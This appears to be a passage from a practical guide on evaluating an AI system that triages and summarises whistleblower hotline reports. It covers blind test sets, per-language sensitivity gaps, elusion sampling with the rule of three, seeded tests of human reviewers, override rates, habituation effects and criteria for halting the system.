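The AI found five more of the serious reports than the triage staff did. If it found 8 that the staff missed, and the staff found 3 that it missed, the test would not prove that the AI is better, because two equally good reviewers would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time. The AI also flagged 95 harmless reports, compared with 6 for the first reader and 9 for the second.

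The test reports must be new to the system. Developers should not have used them for training, as examples in the instructions, or as practice cases while adjusting the instructions' wording. The easiest way to ensure this is to withhold the most recent months of reports from whoever builds or configures the tool.

Summaries need a different answer key, because a file can have many good summaries. Before seeing what the AI wrote, two people should agree on a list of facts that any summary of the file must contain. Otherwise, they may read a fluent summary and decide that the facts it omits don't matter. Testers then count how many of the listed facts are missing, how many statements have no support in the file, and how often the summary states an allegation as fact.

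### Why past labels can carry past neglect

Using the labels already in the case system would be much cheaper, but these reflect the habits of the people who assigned them. If staff used to treat retaliation complaints as minor, an AI that does the same will score well, and one that correctly rates them as serious will appear to produce false alarms.

Outcomes have the same weakness. "Unsubstantiated" can mean that an investigator looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody interviewed the witnesses. The Department of Justice suggests comparing substantiation rates for similar allegations across countries or departments. If investigators substantiate 40% of harassment complaints in Germany and 5% in Poland, the company should find out why before it treats the Polish outcomes as correct answers.

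This is why the two readers start from the original text with the old label and outcome hidden. They can still share the organisation's habits, so at least one should come from outside the team that handled the cases. A test based on past reports can't measure how well the AI would handle reports that employees never made, perhaps because earlier complaints from their site had led to no action.

### Comparing languages, sites and allegations

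An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 50 serious reports were in three languages:

| Language | Serious reports | Found by the AI | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 29 | 97% | 83% to 99% |
| German | 12 | 11 | 92% | 65% to 99% |
| Polish | 8 | 5 | 63% | 31% to 86% |

Three of the AI's five misses were in Polish. If language made no difference, at least three of the five would be Polish only about 2% of the time. That is a strong warning, but a company that also compares ten sites and eight types of allegation has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding at least one such gap by accident. The company should treat the result as a reason to run a second test on new reports rather than as proof.

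Eight reports are too few for a precise answer, and a company may not have many more. A bilingual colleague can add to them by translating the other 42 serious reports into Polish. Because each pair of reports describes the same facts, a lower rating for the Polish version suggests that the language or the translation software affected the result. The same method works for other details that shouldn't matter. Testers can change the accused person's name, make neat prose clumsy or replace "my manager" with "my boss", and check whether the rating changes.

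Paired reports can't fully replace real ones. A careful translation of an English report may not resemble what a frightened Polish employee types on her phone, so the company should add real reports in each language as they arrive.

### Sampling what the AI left unflagged

Once the system is in use, nobody has prepared correct answers to check it against, so someone has to read a sample of its output, especially the reports it did not flag.

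In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, the classifier left 860 unflagged, of which 5 were serious. If the company draws 100 of the 860 at random, each serious report has a good chance of being among the 760 that nobody reads. The chance that all five are is:

(760/860) × (759/859) × (758/858) × (757/857) × (756/856) ≈ 54%

More than half of all such samples would therefore contain no errors. By the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the error rate that would leave a 5% chance of an error-free sample. For small values of *p*, the answer is very close to 3 ÷ *n*.

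If a sample of 100 contains no serious reports, the missed rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 26 of the 860 reports. The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the total, and the exact limit is lower when it isn't. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 860 reports could be serious when a sample contains none.

| Reports sampled | Hours, at 15 minutes each | Chance of finding none of the 5 | Limit by the rule of three | Exact limit |
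|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 54% | 26 | 23 |
| 300 | 75 | 12% | 9 | 6 |
| 430 | 108 | 3% | 6 | 4 |

Reading all 860 takes 215 hours and leaves no serious report unread. A sample would take half that time and still leave doubt, so it makes little sense for a hotline of this size. Sampling suits larger volumes, such as a general inbox with 50,000 messages a year. To support a missed rate below 1 in 1,000 there, the company needs a sample of 3,000 with no misses, which takes 750 hours to read instead of 12,500 for the whole inbox.

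If the sample contains one serious report, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and if it contains two, about 6.3. A company can combine twelve monthly samples of 25 into one sample of 300, as long as neither the system nor the reports changed much during the year.

### Elusion tests

Lawyers use the same method in document review and call it an elusion test. They draw a random sample of the documents the software rejected and count how many are relevant. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

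A low elusion rate can be falsely reassuring when relevant items are rare. In the hotline example, 5 of 860 unflagged reports are serious, an elusion rate of 0.6%, but the classifier missed one in ten serious reports. If there had been only 10 serious reports and it had missed 5, the elusion rate would still have been 0.6%, even though the classifier missed half of them.

The tester therefore has to convert the elusion rate into sensitivity:

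Sensitivity = serious reports found ÷ (serious reports found + elusion rate × unflagged reports)

Suppose the AI has flagged 45 serious reports and a sample of 100 unflagged ones is clean. At the upper limit of 3%, the AI could have missed another 26 serious reports, so the company can only claim a sensitivity of at least 45 ÷ 71, or 63%. A vendor could therefore truthfully report "zero errors in a sample of 100" even if the system misses a third of the serious cases.

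### When to sample by risk

A random sample estimates how often the AI is wrong, but it is a slow way to find particular mistakes. Reviewers can find them faster by checking where mistakes are more likely, such as in reports that scored just below the threshold, very short reports, reports in a language with weak test results, and reports that mention injuries, threats or lost shifts. The error rate in this targeted sample will usually be higher than in the whole queue, so nobody should present it as the system's error rate.

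A company can do both by dividing the queue first. Suppose 160 of the 860 unflagged reports show one of these warning signs. Reviewers read half of them and find 2 serious reports, so that group probably contains about 4. They also read 70 of the other 700 and find none. By the rule of three, those 700 could still contain as many as 30 serious reports. The extra reading in the risky group found two cases quickly but didn't help the company estimate how many serious reports remain in the other group.

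### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

To run a seeded test on Anna Nowak, who leads triage, a tester could take a closed report about retaliation, change the names and places, attach an AI summary that leaves out the retaliation, and put the case in her normal queue. Nowak passes if she notices the omission.

The test set should also contain cases where the AI is right. Otherwise a reviewer who changes everything would get a perfect score.

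Suppose the team catches 28 of 40 seeded errors, or 70%. The 95% interval runs from 55% to 82%. That is precise enough to show that review isn't a reliable safeguard, but not to compare two teams. Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. Someone who misses three of six seeded errors may have been unlucky, so a manager should use the result to decide on training or a closer look, not discipline.

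Seeding may also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people catch more errors when errors are common. If the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and the company adds 40 outputs with seeded errors, the share of wrong outputs nearly triples, from 2% to 5.8%. This helps while the tests continue, but the company can't assume that reviewers will do as well after the tests stop.

A seeded hotline report must not contain details that could identify a real reporter, and nobody should investigate a real employee because of it. The tester can mark seeds in a field that reviewers can't see, intercept each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, and exclude it from the statistics. Reviewers should know that the company uses seeds, but not which cases are seeds. In Germany, the works council generally has a say because the software can monitor employees' performance.

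The company should also test the whole process. The Department of Justice suggests tracking a report through the hotline from start to finish. A tester could submit a report in Polish that mentions a threat, late on a Friday, and record when someone reads it, whether the translation preserves the threat, and who gains access. This can reveal problems that separate tests of the AI and the reviewers miss, such as an alert about an urgent report going to a former employee's mailbox.

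### Seeded tests at airports and in hospitals

Airport security has used seeded tests for decades. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the image, a message on the screen identifies it as a test. If they don't, the screen shows what they missed. Airports use the results for training and to see which threats screeners find hard.

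Undercover testers also try to carry forbidden items through the checkpoint. In June 2015, ABC News reported that US testers had got fake explosives or weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers knew the checkpoints' procedures well, so an ordinary smuggler would probably have succeeded less often. The figure covers scanners, searches and staff together, so it doesn't measure how well people read X-ray images. But it shows how badly a process can fail even though its operators are trained and regularly tested.

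Seeded cases belong in the normal queue, because the radiologists described earlier missed far more cancers among their everyday cases than in a laboratory session where cancer was common. A compliance team that tests its reviewers in an annual workshop, where half the cases contain errors, could similarly overestimate how well they catch errors in their daily work.

Giving reviewers feedback on seeded cases may also improve their performance. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the number of rare targets that volunteers missed afterwards. The volunteers were searching images, so it is uncertain how well this would work for someone comparing a summary with a witness statement. It would be easy to try, since the company already has the seeded cases.

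### Override rates and repeat reviews

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. The case system records it automatically, so it often appears in reports to management. Management can tell very little about the quality of review from the rate alone, as these three invented teams show. Each team reviews 1,000 outputs.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 20 | 100 | 20 |
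| Errors corrected | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 2 | 5 | 85 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Errors after review | 4 | 90 | 90 |

Teams A and B override the AI at the same rate, but Team A has a good system and attentive reviewers, while Team B approves most of the AI's mistakes. Team C overrides the AI five times as often as either team and makes the AI's output much worse, so a manager who set a target for overrides would reward Team C.

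The rate at which reviewers change the AI's output is more informative when compared between reviewers or over time. If reviewers receive cases at random and usually change 4% of them, a reviewer who changes none of 200 needs attention, because that would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 times. With only 50 cases, it would happen about 13% of the time. If the rate falls steadily for months while the system stays the same, reviewers may have stopped checking.

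Both seeded tests and repeat reviews can tell Teams A and B apart. In a repeat review, a second person works through a few randomly chosen cases each month from the source material, without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's answer. If they disagree with the final decision in 5 of 50 cases, the disagreement rate is 10%, with an interval from about 4% to 21%. Someone then has to settle each disagreement, because the second person can also be wrong. Repeat reviews use real cases and errors rather than imitations, but they find few errors when errors are rare.

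### What happens as people get used to the AI

A short trial can mislead because people change how they use a tool over time. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects separately. Suppose reviewers who have never used the AI handle 85% of test cases correctly. On their first day with it, they handle 91% correctly. After six months with it, they handle 86% correctly, and when the company then takes the AI away, they handle only 80% correctly.

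- The **immediate effect** is the change when people first get the AI, here +6 percentage points.
- The **habituation effect** is the difference between long-term users and people using it for the first time, here −5 points.
- The **global effect** compares long-term users with people who never had the AI. It is the sum of the first two, here +1 point.
- The **skilling effect** compares people who have lost the AI after long use with people who never had it, here −5 points.

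A one-week trial would have shown a six-point improvement, but the lasting benefit is only one point. The company would also have missed the loss of skill, which matters when the system fails or the company has to stop using it.

Wang and Baiocchi's design measures all four by randomly assigning some people to use the AI throughout and others never to use it, while the rest start or stop at different times. They developed it for yes-or-no decisions with a tool that doesn't change during the trial, though they expect the same ideas to apply to language models. A large bank with hundreds of alert analysts could run such a trial, but a compliance team of six is too small.

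A small team can use silent deployment, where the software records the AI's output but hides it from the reviewer. Before launch, the company does this for every case and compares the AI's answers with what people decided without it. After launch, it hides the output on, say, one case in ten to see what reviewers still notice for themselves. This doesn't show how they would have worked if they had never used the AI, because months of using it have changed how they handle the hidden cases. Wang and Baiocchi found that trials which switch the AI on and off from case to case can give biased results for this reason.

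### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system and conditions tested. The company should rerun the full test set whenever the model version, instructions, category list or threshold changes. Vendors sometimes update models without telling customers, so the contract should require notice and let the company keep the old version until it finishes testing.

Testers should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version found 45 of the 50 serious reports and the new one found 46. The new version may have missed three of those 45 and found four others. If one of the three concerns a blocked fire exit, the company has good reason to delay the update despite the better total.

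A new language or country needs its own test reports, because good results in German don't carry over to Romanian. New reviewers, a heavier caseload or a redesigned screen can affect how well people review the AI's output even if the model stays the same, so the company should repeat the seeded tests after any of these changes.

Shifts in the reports are harder to notice. They may become longer because employees draft them with AI, or a new business may bring complaints about subjects that the classifier has rarely seen. The company can watch the share of reports that the AI flags, but this share varies a lot when there are few reports. If the AI normally flags 14% of the 83 reports a hotline receives each month, the company should expect about 12 flags, and anything from 6 to 17 is ordinary. A stable share doesn't prove that nothing has changed, as HMRC discovered with its travel data. The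 company should also monitor the reports' length, language, subject and site.

Regular tests limit how long a fault can last, even when nothing seems to have changed. US companies have a particular reason to test often. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes a rule for cases where a whistleblower reports internally and also goes to the Justice Department before the company does. The company can still avoid prosecution if, among other conditions, it reports itself within 120 days of receiving the internal report. If the AI buries that report just after a quarterly test, the next test comes about 91 days later, and even if it finds the report, the company has only about 29 days left to investigate and decide.

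### Who should run the tests

The people who chose, configured or sell the tool shouldn't be the only ones testing it. In New York, outside auditors discovered that the city's technology office had overstated its chatbot's accuracy. A vendor's test results help a buyer decide which products to try, but they come from other organisations' data and don't include the buyer's reviewers.

Internal audit is often a good choice to run the test, because it is used to sampling and usually reports to the board's audit committee. It may need help from a statistician and from investigators who can recognise a serious report. A smaller company can use an outside firm or exchange testers with another department. Anyone who reads hotline reports for a test needs the same authorisation and duty of confidentiality as the case team.

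Some companies are too small for these tests. At the median reporting rate, an employer with 1,000 people receives about 16 reports a year, of which perhaps one is serious, so it could not establish the AI's sensitivity from its own data. Such an employer should have a person read every report and should submit a few test reports a year to check that the process works. The Justice Department's memo allows for this, since its criteria include whether controls suit the risks.

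### Results that should stop use

Before the first test, the company should decide which results will stop the system. Otherwise people who have already paid for a tool, or come to rely on it, will find reasons to accept a bad result. The limits below are reasonable starting points rather than legal standards.

| Result | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| The AI rates a clear threat to life as minor | Stop using its ratings to delay or route reports until someone has found the cause |
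| The AI misses 8 or more of 50 serious test reports | Don't launch that version, or return to the last one that passed |
| A second test confirms a large gap for one language | Switch off ratings in that language |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of seeded errors in serious cases | Hide the AI's output until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment, and test again |
| The records don't show what the AI produced or who reviewed it | Stop using the output in decisions about employees |

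Any limit based on a small test will sometimes give the wrong answer. If 8 or more misses in 50 count as a failure, a system with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail about 12% of the time, and one with 80% about 81%. A company can repeat a failed test on new reports, but it should keep the system switched off meanwhile and count both results. Almost any system will eventually pass if the company just keeps repeating the test.

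One person needs the authority to stop the system without asking the department that depends on it, and a plan for handling its work once it is off. For a hotline, people can read the reports in the order they arrive. Software that screens 100,000 payments is harder to replace, so the company may have to go back to simple rules and accept more false alarms for a while.

Stopping the system doesn't correct the errors it has already made, so someone has to review the outputs since the last test it passed, starting with low-rated reports and any decision against an employee. With quarterly tests and 1,000 reports a year, that is about 250 reports, or 63 hours of reading.
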